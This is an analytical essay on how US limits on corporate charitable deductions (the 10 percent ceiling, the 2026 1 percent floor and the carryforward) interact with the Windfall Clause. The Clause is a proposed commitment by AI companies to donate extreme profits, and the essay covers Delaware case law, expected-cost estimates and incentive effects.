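# US limits on corporate charitable deductions and the design of the Windfall Clause

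## The deduction limits and the promise they apply to

A US corporation may subtract charitable gifts from the income on which it pays federal tax, within limits. A longstanding ceiling limits the deduction to 10 percent of the corporation's taxable income for the year. Since 2026, a floor has also limited the deduction to giving above 1 percent of taxable income. Both rules are in section 170 of the Internal Revenue Code, the federal tax statute.

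The Windfall Clause is a proposed commitment for AI companies. A firm that adopts it binds itself in advance to donate part of its profits if they ever become extremely large, roughly 1% of the world's annual economic output. Under the best-known version, the firm would donate 20% of its profits between 1% and 10% of world output, and 50% of any profits above that. US law lets a corporation deduct donations only up to about 10% of its income, so the firm may not be able to deduct everything it has promised to give.

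### What a deduction is worth

A deduction lowers taxable income rather than directly lowering the tax. A corporation with $100 of income owes $21 at the federal rate of 21 percent. If it gives $5 to charity and can deduct the whole gift, it pays tax on $95, or $19.95. The deduction saves it $1.05, so the gift costs it $3.95. If it can deduct nothing, it still owes $21 and the gift costs the full $5. Leaving state taxes aside, each dollar given outside the limits therefore costs a corporation 21 cents more than a dollar given inside them.

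### The ceiling

Section 170(b)(2) sets the percentage limits for corporations, which are based on taxable income, not the profit a company reports to its shareholders. *Navigating the New 1 Percent Floor On Corporate Charitable Deductions* (Quesenberry and Tucker, 2025) explains that a corporation calculates this income as if it had made no charitable gifts. The corporation also ignores the deduction for dividends received from other companies, most of the other special deductions for corporations, and any capital losses carried back from later years. Each of these would reduce the base, so ignoring them raises the dollar limit somewhat.

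Operating losses carried forward from earlier years reduce the taxable income used to calculate the ceiling. An AI developer that lost money for a decade while it built its systems, and then began to earn a great deal, might therefore have taxable income well below its reported profit for a while, and a correspondingly low ceiling. The calculation can also be complicated, because the use of old losses has its own limit, 80 percent of taxable income. Quesenberry and Tucker point out that neither the Code nor the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) gives an order in which to apply limits that depend on one another. Many practitioners think the technically correct method is to use simultaneous equations.

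A corporation can deduct charitable gifts of up to 10 percent of its base. A few kinds of gift have higher limits, such as 15 percent for certain donated food and 100 percent for certain conservation gifts by farming and Native-owned corporations. Cash donated from an AI company's profits would fall under the general 10 percent limit.

The deduction ceiling has changed over time. In an example in the Code of Federal Regulations (*26 CFR 1.170A-11*), a corporation with $100,000 of taxable income gives $20,000 in 1970 but deducts only $5,000, because the ceiling was then 5 percent. Congress later raised it to 10 percent, and allowed 25 percent for certain gifts in 2020 and 2021. The limit for donated food, for instance, rose from 15 to 25 percent for 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax Issues Relating to Charitable Contributions and Organizations* (2026). A firm that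 signs a Windfall Clause now may not owe anything under it for decades, if ever, and the ceiling could change before it pays.

### The floor and the carryforward

Congress added the floor in July 2025, in section 70426 of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act (Public Law 119-21). It applies to tax years that begin after 2025 and uses the same measure of taxable income as the ceiling. A corporation with $100 of taxable income deducts nothing if it gives $1 or less, and deducts $4 if it gives $5.

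The floor is the limit that affects ordinary companies. CECP (2026), a business association that surveys corporate giving, found that roughly four in five of the 152 companies in its latest survey give too little to exceed it. Very few firms come near the ceiling, which helps explain why nobody seems to have made it a priority to work out exactly what happens there.

A corporation that gives more than the ceiling allows may carry the excess forward and deduct it in one of the next five tax years. Three details of this carryforward matter for anyone who gives on a very large scale:

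- Gifts made in the current year use up the room under the ceiling first. Older gifts get whatever room is left, oldest first, and expire after the fifth year.
- Gifts that the corporation carries forward face the floor and the ceiling again in the later year, along with that year's own gifts.
- The slice of giving below the floor can also move forward, but only out of a year in which the corporation's gifts exceeded the ceiling. In any other year that slice is lost for good.

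The last of these creates a cliff. Quesenberry and Tucker consider a corporation with $10 million of taxable income. If it gives $1 million in 2026, it deducts $900,000 and permanently loses the deduction for the $100,000 below the floor. If it gives one dollar more, it exceeds the ceiling, so it still deducts $900,000 but carries $100,001 into 2027. It can then give $900,000 a year, which together with the carryforward again exceeds the ceiling by one dollar, and keep carrying the $100,000 forward until 2031, when the original extra dollar expires and it has to give another.

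### Nine percent or ten

Practitioners have disagreed about whether a corporation that gives more than 10 percent of its taxable income may deduct 10 percent or only the 9 percent between the floor and the ceiling. The example above assumes one of these answers.

In *Planning for new charitable contribution limits* (The Tax Adviser, July 2026), by tax specialists at the accounting firm PwC, a corporation with $100 of taxable income gives $12, deducts $9 and carries forward $3. The law firm Foster Garvey reached a different result in *One Big Beautiful Bill Act, H.R. 1* (2025), where a corporation with $1 million of taxable income gives $120,000, deducts $100,000 and carries forward $20,000. Foster Garvey subtracts the floor from the gift first, leaving $110,000, and then applies the ceiling, which reduces the deduction to $100,000. The comparison below scales both results to $100 of taxable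 income.

| Gift | Deduction this year | Carried forward | Lost for good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 | $0 | $0 | $1 |
| $5 | $4 | $0 | $1 |
| $10 | $9 | $0 | $1 |
| $12, on the 9 percent reading | $9 | $3 | $0 |
| $12, on the 10 percent reading | $10 | $2 | $0 |

The wording of the statute favors the 9 percent reading. Before 2026, according to the amendment notes to the U.S. Code, the provision capped a corporation's "total deductions" at 10 percent of taxable income. It now allows a deduction "only to the extent that the aggregate of such contributions" exceeds 1 percent and does not exceed 10 percent. Both percentages now apply to what the corporation gives, so it can deduct at most 9 percent of taxable income. The 10 percent reading requires subtracting the 1 percent floor first and then applying the cap to what remains, which is closer to how the old text worked. Still, Quesenberry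 and Tucker thought both readings were reasonable, and said that using 9 percent in their examples did not indicate a preference.

They were writing before May 2026, when the staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation, which analyses tax law for Congress, published its general explanation of the act, the "Bluebook". According to KPMG's *JCT general explanation of “One Big Beautiful Bill” (“Bluebook”)* (2026), the staff wrote that a corporation may deduct contributions of only "up to nine percent" of taxable income, but conceded that a "technical correction may be needed" for the statute to reflect that intent. The Bluebook therefore does not settle the matter, and KPMG adds that, as courts have held, a Bluebook is not official legislative history.

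So 9 percent is the better reading, and a careful firm would plan on it, but a taxpayer could still argue for 10. Two months after the Bluebook, the PwC specialists still called the language on carrying the floor amount forward ambiguous and knew of no guidance that clarified it. There is also little sign that Congress will step in. Independent Sector's *119th Congress* (2026), which tracks tax legislation for charities, lists no bill introduced between mid-February and mid-April 2026 that would correct or repeal the corporate floor. Council on Foundations' *Legislation We are Monitoring* includes no such bill either, though lists of this kind can be incomplete.

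The choice of reading matters very little for a corporation that gives $12 once, because the deduction and the carryforward add up to $12 either way and only the timing differs. A corporation that gives well above the ceiling every year permanently loses one percentage point of taxable income in deductions under the less generous reading, because its current gifts fill all the available room each year and it never gets to use what it carried forward. With $5 trillion of taxable income, one point is $50 billion of deduction, or $10.5 billion of tax a year at 21 percent.

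### Where the Windfall Clause comes from

The Windfall Clause concerns profits measured in trillions of dollars. The philosopher Nick Bostrom floated the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that surpass human intelligence. He suggested that a firm might pay out its profits in the usual way up to some very high level, say a trillion dollars a year, and share anything above that with all of humanity.

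Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford then turned the suggestion into a commitment that a company could sign. They sketched it in a short paper (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) and developed it in a longer report (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), both titled *The Windfall Clause*. They worry about a future in which AI can do most human work and a few companies collect most of the proceeds. The donations could then pay for retraining, support people who can no longer find work, and reach countries that would receive none of the tax revenue. Signing would also give a company a credible way to show that it intends to develop AI for everyone's benefit.

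Governments could instead tax such profits, and O'Keefe and colleagues grant in the 2019 paper that this might be better overall. They favor the Clause partly for practical reasons. It needs the consent of individual firms rather than political majorities, and a firm may well consent more readily while the windfall is remote. They also suggest that the contract could release a firm from its obligations if the Clause and taxes together became too heavy a burden. The Clause was therefore always going to interact with taxes, but a firm might not expect to owe tax on money it has given away.

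The Clause is a contract between a signatory, the firm that agrees to it, and a distributor, which receives the payments and spends them or passes them on. In the 2020 report, O'Keefe and colleagues define profits as income before income taxes. A signatory's obligation therefore depends on its pre-tax profit, while its deduction depends on its taxable income, and the two figures can differ widely.

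### The Windfall Function

The Windfall Function is the formula that determines how much a signatory owes on a year's profits. The version in the 2019 paper works like a bracketed income tax, with brackets set as shares of gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. A signatory owes nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of GWP, 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of GWP, 20 percent of profits between 1 and 10 percent of GWP, and 50 percent of profits above 10 percent of GWP.

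O'Keefe and colleagues offer these numbers as a preliminary proposal, but there are reasons for the structure. Tying the brackets to GWP keeps the promise limited to firms that are huge relative to the world economy, regardless of inflation and growth. The 1 percent bracket makes a signatory pay a small amount before it earns a true windfall, which shows that it intends to be bound and tests the clause's procedures. Since the top rate is 50 percent, the firm always has a reason to earn more, whereas under Bostrom's version it would keep nothing above the threshold.

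The paper gives the example of a signatory that makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). That profit is a little under 1.9 percent of gross world product, which puts the signatory in the 20 percent bracket.

| Slice of profit | Amount in the slice | Rate | Owed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 0.1% of GWP | $268 billion | 0% | $0 |
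| 0.1% to 1% of GWP | $2,412 billion | 1% | $24.12 billion |
| Above 1% of GWP | $2,320 billion | 20% | $464 billion |
| Total | $5,000 billion | | $488.12 billion |

The obligation of $488.12 billion is about 9.8 percent of the firm's profit. The 20 and 50 percent rates apply only to the top slices of profit, so the share of total profit that a signatory gives away rises more slowly than the rates do. A firm whose profits equal 1 percent of GWP gives away 0.9 percent of them. At 10 percent of GWP the share is about 18 percent, and at 20 percent of GWP it is about 34 percent.

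Neither the firm's profit for a year nor the GWP figure is final until the year is over, so a signatory would naturally pay in the following year and take the deduction against the later year's income. However, The Tax Adviser notes that a corporation that uses accrual accounting may count a gift in the earlier year if its board approves the gift before that year ends and the firm pays within three and a half months after the year's end.

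### Two places where the limits matter

The deduction limits matter both when directors sign the promise and when the firm pays, decades later. Directors need to know that the promise is lawful when they sign it, and courts in Delaware, whose law governs many large American companies, have used the 10 percent ceiling as a guide to how much a company may reasonably give. When the firm pays, the limits determine how much tax it still owes on the money it has given away. If taxable income equaled pre-tax profit, a signatory's payments would exceed 10 percent of its income once its profits passed about 1.91 percent of GWP. The profits of the firm in the example are slightly below that threshold, at just under 1.87 percent.

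## The authors' case: the cap does not make the promise unlawful

Delaware's corporation statute allows companies to donate to charity and sets no limit on the amount. Directors must still use that power in the best interests of the corporation, and a shareholder who thinks they have given away too much can sue. In the 2020 report, O'Keefe and colleagues consider whether such a shareholder could defeat a Windfall Clause, since a large enough windfall would commit the firm to giving more than it can deduct. They conclude that the Clause should survive such a suit.

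### How Delaware courts judge a gift

Under the business judgment rule, courts usually defer to directors' spending decisions if the directors were informed, had no personal stake and acted in good faith. The benefit to the company can be as vague as goodwill.

A charitable gift must also be reasonable in amount. That test comes from *Theodora Holding Corp. v. Henderson*, a 1969 dispute over a camp for underprivileged boys, summarized in a Quimbee case brief for law students. Girard Henderson controlled the company Alexander Dawson, and in 1967 he asked its board to give stock worth $528,000 to a foundation that would finance the camp. One director objected, and Henderson got the gift approved by getting rid of five directors. His ex-wife's holding company, which owned a large amount of Alexander Dawson stock, sued.

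The Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate disputes, upheld the gift. It held that the gift had to be reasonable, and that the federal tax rules on corporate gifts were a "helpful guide" to what was reasonable. The gift was about 2.8 percent of Alexander Dawson's total income of $19.1 million that year, when the ceiling was 5 percent. Another brief of the case, LexPlug's *Theodora Holding Corporation v. Henderson*, states that the money must also go to a legitimate charitable organization. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether one possible distributor they sketch, a trust with every living person as a beneficiary, could count as charitable.

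The next case involved a much larger gift. In 1989 the directors of Occidental Petroleum agreed to build a museum for the art collection of its chief executive, Armand Hammer. According to the Supreme Court of Delaware's *Kahn v. Sullivan* (1991), the company would spend about $50 million on construction, including a garage for its own use, and an estimated $35.6 million on an annuity to fund the museum's early years. The museum would get its building rent-free for thirty years. Several shareholders sued, and two settled. Others, including California's public employees' pension fund, objected that the settlement gave shareholders too little. The Court of Chancery approved the settlement in *Sullivan v. Hammer* (1990), and the objectors appealed.

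The two sides disagreed about the size of the gift. In the briefs, O'Keefe and colleagues found one estimate of 7 percent of Occidental's net income and another of 15 to 17 percent. The Court of Chancery called the gift reasonable and the Supreme Court affirmed, but neither court chose between the estimates. The figures in the opinion allow a rough check. The construction budget and the annuity add up to $85.6 million, about 15 percent of Occidental's 1988 pre-tax earnings of $574 million. If the higher estimate was right, the courts tolerated a gift well above the ceiling, which by then was 10 percent.

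However, the Court of Chancery had to decide only whether the shareholders' claims were weak enough to justify a small settlement, and it thought it "reasonably probable" that the claim of waste would fail. The Supreme Court then asked only whether the lower court had abused its discretion. Neither court held a trial on whether a company may give away 15 percent of its income. The Chancery judge even remarked that, as a member of the committee that approved the museum, the judge "might vote against the Museum project".

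Besides the percentage, the Court of Chancery considered Occidental's net worth, its pre-tax income and the tax benefits of the gift. A rich signatory's net worth would help justify its donation, but the tax benefits would help less because a company gets no immediate deduction for donations above the ceiling.

Procedure seems to have mattered at least as much as the size of the gift. Occidental's board gave the decision to eight outside directors, who had a 96-page legal memorandum, a tax opinion and, eventually, independent lawyers. A board that wanted to sign a Windfall Clause would do well to assemble a similar file. O'Keefe and colleagues also point to cases in which Delaware judges doubted the independence of a manager whose nonprofit employer had received large donations, so the board should keep anyone who works for the distributor out of the vote. Merely sitting on a charity's board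 has not raised the same doubts.

O'Keefe and colleagues found no modern case in which an American court struck down a corporate gift. That is encouraging for a signatory, but they found only six challenges, and two of those were friendly suits, in which both sides wanted the gift upheld.

### Judging the promise on the day of signing

The companies in these cases gave known sums that they would pay soon, whereas a signatory does not know whether it will ever owe anything substantial. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore think a court should judge the promise by its expected cost when the directors made it, not by comparing the payments after a windfall with the 10 percent ceiling. The expected cost is the cost if the windfall comes, multiplied by the chance that it comes, and discounted because any payment is far away.

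This follows from the reason for the business judgment rule. Shareholders do better when directors take risks with good odds, and directors would avoid those risks if judges could punish them for every bad result. Judges also tend to find an outcome more foreseeable once they know it happened. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a 2007 Chancery decision about Tyson Foods, which had promised benefits to a consultant's wife after his death. The court wrote that a claim of waste would depend on the risk the company accepted when it signed the contract, not on what it eventually paid.

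Their main analogy is with stock options. In 2005 Facebook granted its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, options to buy shares at six cents each. He exercised them in 2012 and 2013, buying 120 million shares and gaining over $5.3 billion before tax. Paying him that much in 2005 would have been absurd, since investors had valued the whole company at $100 million earlier that year. But the exercise price equaled the value of the shares on the day of the grant, and nobody thinks the grant was unlawful because Facebook later became far more valuable.

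The analogy works well for timing but less well for what the company gets in return. Options pay executives for their work and give them a reason to raise the share price. They are not gifts, so the reasonableness test for gifts does not apply to them. A signatory would need other benefits, and O'Keefe and colleagues suggest goodwill, easier recruitment of AI researchers, and a lower risk that governments will tax or seize its profits. These benefits would begin at signing, long before the payments.

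The long delay may help the directors. OpenCasebook's *Theodora Holding Corp. v. Henderson*, a teaching note on the 1969 case, explains that a board must pursue the company's value over the long term but decides how long that is. A longer term gives the board more discretion.

### The expected cost

O'Keefe and colleagues estimate the cost using their example of a signatory that earns $5 trillion in 2060 and owes $488.12 billion. They suppose that in 2019 a firm has a 1 percent chance of getting there, after which it owes the same amount every year forever, and a 99 percent chance of never owing anything. They discount at 10 percent a year, roughly the cost of capital for internet software firms. In 2010 dollars, the calculation is:

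0.01 × $488.12 billion × 0.9^41 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = $649 million

This formula multiplies by 0.9 for each year of delay, but discounting at 10 percent normally means dividing by 1.1, or multiplying by about 0.909. The small difference compounds over four decades, and the usual method gives about $1.08 billion. Inflation is a further problem, because the payments are in constant 2010 dollars while a published cost of capital normally includes expected inflation. Subtracting 2 percentage points for inflation and discounting at 8 percent would raise the figure to about $2.8 billion.

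In their 2019 paper, as in the longer report, O'Keefe and colleagues compare the Clause's cost with the donations of Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate cash donor of 2015, which gave the equivalent of $414 million. They describe the Clause as only 60 percent more expensive, but at $1.08 billion it would be 2.6 times as expensive. But Gilead gave its money in a single year, while the Clause figure covers every payment a signatory might ever make, so the comparison makes the Clause look more expensive than it is.

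None of this would matter much to a large technology company. The probability and date of a windfall matter far more. The table below uses the standard discounting method at 10 percent and keeps the yearly obligation at $488.12 billion. The rows between the first and last change one assumption at a time, and the last row shows hypothetical assumptions for 2026, not a forecast.

| Year of signing | Chance of windfall | First payment | Expected cost (2010 dollars) |
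| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 1% | 2060 | $1.08 billion |
| 2026 | 1% | 2060 | $2.10 billion |
| 2026 | 1% | 2036 | $20.7 billion |
| 2026 | 10% | 2036 | $207 billion |

The expected cost rises by a factor of about 190. If anything, the figures in the last two rows are too low, because $5 trillion would be a larger share of the smaller world economy of 2036, so the firm would owe more on it.

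A promise with an expected cost of $207 billion is no longer cheap for any company. A gift of that size in a single year would exceed 10 percent of any company's income. The directors would need to point to benefits on a similar scale, and judges may not accept their estimates. In the Occidental case, the settling parties valued putting the company's name on the museum at about $10 million, and the Court of Chancery viewed that estimate with "a good deal of skepticism".

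A better ex ante argument for a firm in this position is that the Clause takes a fixed share of the expected windfall and leaves shareholders the rest, before tax. The probability and the discount rate apply to the windfall profits as well as to the donations, so that share is 9.8 percent in every row of the table. If the company has plenty of other business, the cost is a small part of its value. For a lab whose investors are paying mainly for the chance of a windfall, it could be around a tenth of the company's value, and more if the windfall might be larger than in the example. O'Keefe and colleagues' claim that windfall profits make up very little of a signatory's present value is true only while the windfall is remote.

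They call the project time-sensitive because a firm with a clear prospect of a windfall would find the Clause more costly and be less likely to sign. They also accept that signing might breach the directors' duties if windfall profits were imminent. So the ex ante argument is strong if a firm signs early and weakens the longer it waits.

### Keeping the promise decades later

A shareholder might also wait until the windfall arrives and then try to stop the payments. O'Keefe and colleagues reject the odd result that directors could be free to sign the Clause yet breach their duties by honoring it. They argue that Delaware law does not require a later board to break the promise if it was a reasonable business judgment when the directors made it. Directors constantly make decisions based on expected value, and some inevitably turn out badly.

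A late lawsuit would also face a time limit. Delaware judges normally allow three years from the wrongful act for a claim that directors breached their duties. In *Kahn v. Seaboard Corp.*, a company had chartered seven ships for ten years in 1986. A shareholder sued in 1990, claiming that the contract favored insiders and that performing it was a continuing wrong. The court held that any wrong had occurred when the company became bound, and that the payments after that were "legal obligations, not wrongs". By the same logic, a shareholder would have three years from the signing of a Windfall Clause to challenge it.

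Even a shareholder with a good claim might not get an order to stop the payments, because the court would weigh the harm to others. When shareholders of the energy company El Paso challenged its merger with Kinder Morgan, the judge thought they would probably win on the merits but still refused to rewrite the agreement, because Kinder Morgan had never agreed to the new terms. A distributor with a contractual right to the money would be in a similar position to Kinder Morgan.

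These protections have exceptions. The three-year period is a strong guideline, but judges can depart from it in unusual circumstances, which might include a contract to give away hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Courts also protect the other party to a contract only if it is innocent. In the *Revlon* takeover case, the court blocked a friendly bidder's contractual rights, apparently in part because it thought the bidder had helped the board shut out a rival. A distributor that the signatory's executives had set up and controlled would therefore have a weaker claim than an independent one.

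### Where the tax limit is a poor guide

The ceiling is far above what companies normally give. O'Keefe and colleagues say the typical Fortune 500 company gives about 1 percent of pre-tax earnings, which fits with CECP's finding that most companies it surveyed do not exceed the new floor. In the 1960s and 1970s, an informal "5 percent club" of leading American firms donated 5 percent of pre-tax earnings, the same percentage as the ceiling at the time. If a court measured reasonableness by common practice instead of by the tax code, it would start from about a tenth of the current ceiling. The Windfall Function's 1 percent bracket would pass easily, but its 20 percent bracket would look extraordinary. A court could plausibly use this measure, since the memorandum for Occidental's directors compared the museum with other companies' donations.

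Congress also changes the limits for reasons that have little to do with directors' duties. The new floor, for instance, is not a good reason to think that a very small gift is unreasonable.

The 10 percent guide is least useful for an AI lab that loses money. Such a lab has no taxable income, so a court that applied the ceiling literally would find even a small donation excessive. A court would instead have to use another measure, perhaps net worth, as in the Occidental case. The lab would still have to justify its promise based on expected cost, and for a lab with few assets and a real chance of enormous profits, that cost could be large compared with what it owns now.

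Some of the leading labs could answer differently because they are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose charters name a public benefit. In Delaware, the directors of such a company must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the named benefit, and the interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation since its founding in 2021, and OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into one in October 2025. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta are ordinary corporations.

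The 2020 analysis concerns ordinary corporations, whose directors have to defend the Clause as good for the company. Anthropic's charter commits it to developing AI for the long-term benefit of humanity, and OpenAI's mission is similar, so their directors could defend large donations as part of the company's purpose. They would still have to balance that purpose against shareholders' interests, and shareholders who own enough stock can sue to enforce this duty. It seems unclear how the reasonableness test applies to public benefit corporations like these. A company can also give up this status, as xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did in 2024. The status brings no tax advantage, since a public benefit corporation pays income tax like any other corporation and has the same limit on charitable deductions.

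## The case that the cap makes the promise more expensive

A signatory that can lawfully make its payments may still owe tax on the money it has given away. O'Keefe and colleagues mention that the Windfall Function could account for a signatory's taxes, and that this might be necessary to avoid distorting its decisions, but they propose no adjustment because they consider the subject too complex. In a footnote, they also set aside whether a government could tax windfall profits without letting the firm deduct its payments. US law already denies the deduction for payments above the ceiling.

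They compare a signatory's obligations at very high profits to "a second layer of taxation". If the whole payment were deductible, the firm would pay ordinary tax only on the profit it kept. Under the current limits, it also pays tax on some of the profit it gives away.

O'Keefe and colleagues do not estimate the extra tax, so the calculations in this section are new. The calculations apply the current limits to the Windfall Function and assume that taxable income equals pre-tax profit, both measured before the payment. They also assume a 21 percent tax rate, no other gifts by the firm, a distributor that is a qualifying charity, and payment in the year the firm earns the profit. The firm can deduct at most 9 percent of its taxable income.

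### Where the limits bite

In the 1 percent bracket, none of the payment is deductible. A firm there owes 1 percent of its profits above 0.1 percent of GWP, while the deduction floor is 1 percent of all its profits, so the payment always falls short of the floor by 0.001 percent of GWP. O'Keefe and colleagues meant this bracket as low-cost practice for the larger obligations, but it is the only one in which the firm gets no tax relief.

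In the 20 percent bracket, payments soon exceed the floor. If *p* is the firm's profit as a percentage of GWP, it owes 0.009 + 0.2 × (*p* − 1) percent of GWP. This equals 1 percent of its profit when *p* is about 1.005, and 10 percent when *p* is 1.91. Between those two profit levels, the firm can deduct everything except the part below the floor. Once profit passes 1.91 percent of GWP, the firm's payments grow faster than the amount it can deduct.

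The table shows three cases in a world economy of $268 trillion. The last column is the tax the firm would have avoided if the whole payment had been deductible.

| Profit | Payment | Deductible | Tax saved | Extra tax due to the limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $2.68 trillion (1% of GWP) | $24.12 billion | $0 | $0 | $5.1 billion |
| $5 trillion (1.87%) | $488.12 billion | $438.12 billion | $92.0 billion | $10.5 billion |
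| $26.8 trillion (10%) | $4.85 trillion | $2.41 trillion | $507 billion | $512 billion |

In the last case the firm cannot deduct $2.44 trillion of its payment, so it owes an extra $512 billion in tax, more than the $5 trillion firm gives away in total. Under the 10 percent reading of the statute, the extra tax would be about $455 billion.

These sums are enormous, but less so relative to the cost of the promise. Each dollar a firm pays costs it 79 cents after tax if the payment is fully deductible and a dollar if none of it is, so the limits can raise the cost of the promise by at most about 27 percent. They add 27 percent in the first case, where the payment is less than 1 percent of the firm's profit. They add 3 percent in the second case and 13 percent in the third.

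The extra tax is a cost to shareholders but not a loss to the world, because the US government receives it. But if the purpose is to share the windfall globally, tax paid to one government does little to achieve it. One of the main reasons O'Keefe and colleagues prefer the Clause to a tax is that national taxes mostly benefit the citizens of the country that collects them.

### Why the carryforward expires

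The five-year carryforward does not help a firm that exceeds the ceiling every year, because each year's new payments use up the limit first. If the firm with $26.8 trillion of profit earned the same amount each year, in an economy that does not grow, it would add $2.44 trillion of unused deductions annually. Each year's excess would expire after five years "with no benefit to the taxpayer", as The Tax Adviser's *Deducting corporate charitable contributions* puts it. The firm would end up permanently holding about $12 trillion of deductions it could not use.

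The carryforward is worth more if the windfall is brief. If the same firm's profit fell to $2.68 trillion after one year and stayed there, it could deduct $241 billion in each of the next five years. That would recover about $253 billion of tax, roughly half of what the limits cost it in the windfall year.

Paying in the following year helps if profits are growing fast, because the cap will have risen by then, but it hurts if profits collapse. A firm that earned $5 trillion one year and $2.5 trillion the next would owe $488 billion on the first year's profit but could deduct only $225 billion of that payment in the second year. It could deduct the rest only if later years left room under the cap.

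### The incentive to earn more

The limits weaken a signatory's incentive to earn more but do not remove it. Suppose a firm in the clause's 20 percent bracket already donates more than the deduction ceiling and earns one more dollar. It gives away 20 cents of that dollar. Its maximum deduction rises by 9 cents, so it pays 19 cents in tax on the other 91 cents and keeps 61 cents.

| | No Clause | Clause, fully deductible | Clause, current limits |
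| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kept from an extra dollar, 20 percent bracket | 79 cents | 63 cents | 61 cents |
| Kept from an extra dollar, 50 percent bracket | 79 cents | 40 cents | 31 cents |

Most of the reduction comes from the Clause itself. The deduction limits account for 2 of the 18 cents that a signatory loses in the 20 percent bracket and about 9 of the 48 cents it loses in the 50 percent bracket.

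A more demanding clause could leave a firm worse off for earning more. If Bostrom's version took all pre-tax profit above its threshold, the firm would give away each extra dollar and still owe 19 cents of tax on it.

Larks, a pseudonymous commenter and former equity analyst, made the sharpest criticism of the Clause's incentives in the discussion under *FHI Report*, the Effective Altruism Forum post that announced the 2020 report. Larks considers a moderately risky project that returns 20 percent before tax, which most companies would be glad to have. After a corporate tax of about 25 percent and a 50 percent clause, the project returns only 5 percent, almost certainly less than the firm's cost of capital. The firm would therefore not invest, and society would lose the project.

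This calculation assumes that payments are not deductible. With full deductibility the project would return 7.5 percent, and with a 9 percent maximum about 5.5 percent. Larks says that deductibility does not change the point much, which is right for this project because all three returns are below the 10 percent cost of capital that O'Keefe and colleagues use. But some better projects would meet that cost with full deductibility and fall short under the current limits. To return 10 percent after tax and Clause payments, a project in the top bracket would have to earn 26.7 percent before tax if payments were fully deductible, and 36.7 percent under the current limits. In the 20 percent bracket, it would have to earn 16.7 and 17.5 percent respectively.

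The top bracket starts at profits of 10 percent of GWP, and O'Keefe and colleagues find it hard to imagine any firm reaching it. They estimate that a firm with profits that large would take in half of all the revenue in the world, even with an unusually high profit margin of 20 percent. So the 50 percent rate in Larks's example would apply only in an extreme case.

The example also fits some investments better than others. Companies generally subtract research spending from their profits right away. For a signatory in the 50 percent bracket, an extra dollar of research therefore reduces its payment by 50 cents and its tax by 19 cents, so the research costs the firm 31 cents. The firm also keeps 31 cents of each dollar that the research later earns, so the rate of return is still 20 percent. Research done before the windfall doesn't get this full offset because it reduces no payments, and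 data centers get it only partly because companies spread their costs over several years. O'Keefe and colleagues recognize that the accounting rules need more thought to keep the Clause from punishing prudent reinvestment.

Larks's broader argument draws on a result by the economists Christophe Chamley and Kenneth Judd, who found that in certain models the best long-run tax on capital is zero, because taxing it discourages investment and eventually makes everyone poorer. O'Keefe and colleagues address concerns about innovation in their 2020 report. They argue that the Clause leaves a firm at least half of any extra profit before tax, and that windfall profits are too unlikely to affect its decisions much today. Larks answers that a firm might sign while the cost is low and later find its incentives badly weakened.

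In the discussion, O'Keefe conceded that the Clause would discourage innovation to some extent and that the report had not dealt adequately with the economic literature Larks cited. But O'Keefe thought the benefits probably outweighed this drawback, and that a firm earning a windfall from AI would probably also be imposing large risks on others. O'Keefe compared the Clause to a gas tax that pays for roads, which is a decent policy even though it measures wear and tear imperfectly. This argument supports taking a share of windfall profits, but it gives no reason to take a larger share through the deduction limits, which would send the extra money to the US Treasury.

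The limits also give a signatory more reason to break its promise. In *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, a 2020 critique later posted on the EA Forum, the AI researcher Jan Leike imagines a firm with $11 trillion in annual profits that could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the clause for one year. Those numbers fit a clause that takes nearly all profits above $1 trillion, but under the Windfall Function the firm would owe $1.69 trillion in a $268 trillion economy. Avoiding that payment would be worth $1.33 trillion after tax if it were fully deductible and $1.48 trillion under the current limits, so the limits raise the gain by almost $150 billion a year.

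### When taxable income differs from profit

A company's taxable income is often lower than the profit in its accounts. Tax law may let it deduct the cost of equipment sooner than it does in its accounts. It can also usually deduct employees' gains on stock options, and if its share price soars, those gains may be far larger than the expense in its accounts. These deductions could be very large for a firm on its way to a windfall.

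If the $5 trillion firm has only $2.5 trillion of taxable income, its ceiling is $250 billion. It can then deduct $225 billion of its $488 billion payment, and the limits add about $55 billion to its regular income tax instead of $10.5 billion. If taxable income is always half of profit, a signatory reaches the ceiling when its profit is about 1.27 percent of GWP instead of 1.91 percent. The firm still owes less tax overall, because its regular tax falls from $958 billion to $478 billion, and even the minimum tax described below would raise its bill to only $677 billion.

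This also means the limits do little to discourage tax avoidance. A firm above the ceiling that pays the regular tax saves 21 cents for each dollar it removes from taxable income and loses less than 2 cents from the smaller deduction.

Lower taxable income also lowers the floor, which helps a signatory slightly. If taxable income is less than 90 percent of profit, a firm near the top of the 1 percent bracket can deduct part of its payment. Other giving can help too. A company that already donates 1 percent of its taxable income has met the floor, so its payments in the 1 percent bracket are fully deductible, but it reaches the ceiling sooner, when its profit is about 1.74 percent of GWP.

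Losses from earlier years can sharply lower the ceiling on deductible gifts, but only if they are large relative to a company's income. By Quesenberry and Tucker's formula, a company with enough old losses to reach the 80 percent limit on using them can deduct gifts of only about 1.9 percent of its income before losses and gifts. A firm with $5 trillion of income would need about $3.9 trillion of old losses to reach that limit. Debt can raise the ceiling. Quesenberry and Tucker note that companies can generally deduct interest only up to 30 percent of a version of taxable income, so a developer that borrowed heavily to build data centers might have taxable income above its reported profit, and so could deduct more gifts.

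Companies subtract gifts when they calculate pre-tax profit, but the deduction limits use income before gifts. O'Keefe and colleagues' example seems to measure profit before the payment. If the Clause instead used profit after the payment, the firm in the example would owe about $407 billion, or $81 billion less. The contract should therefore specify which measure of profit applies.

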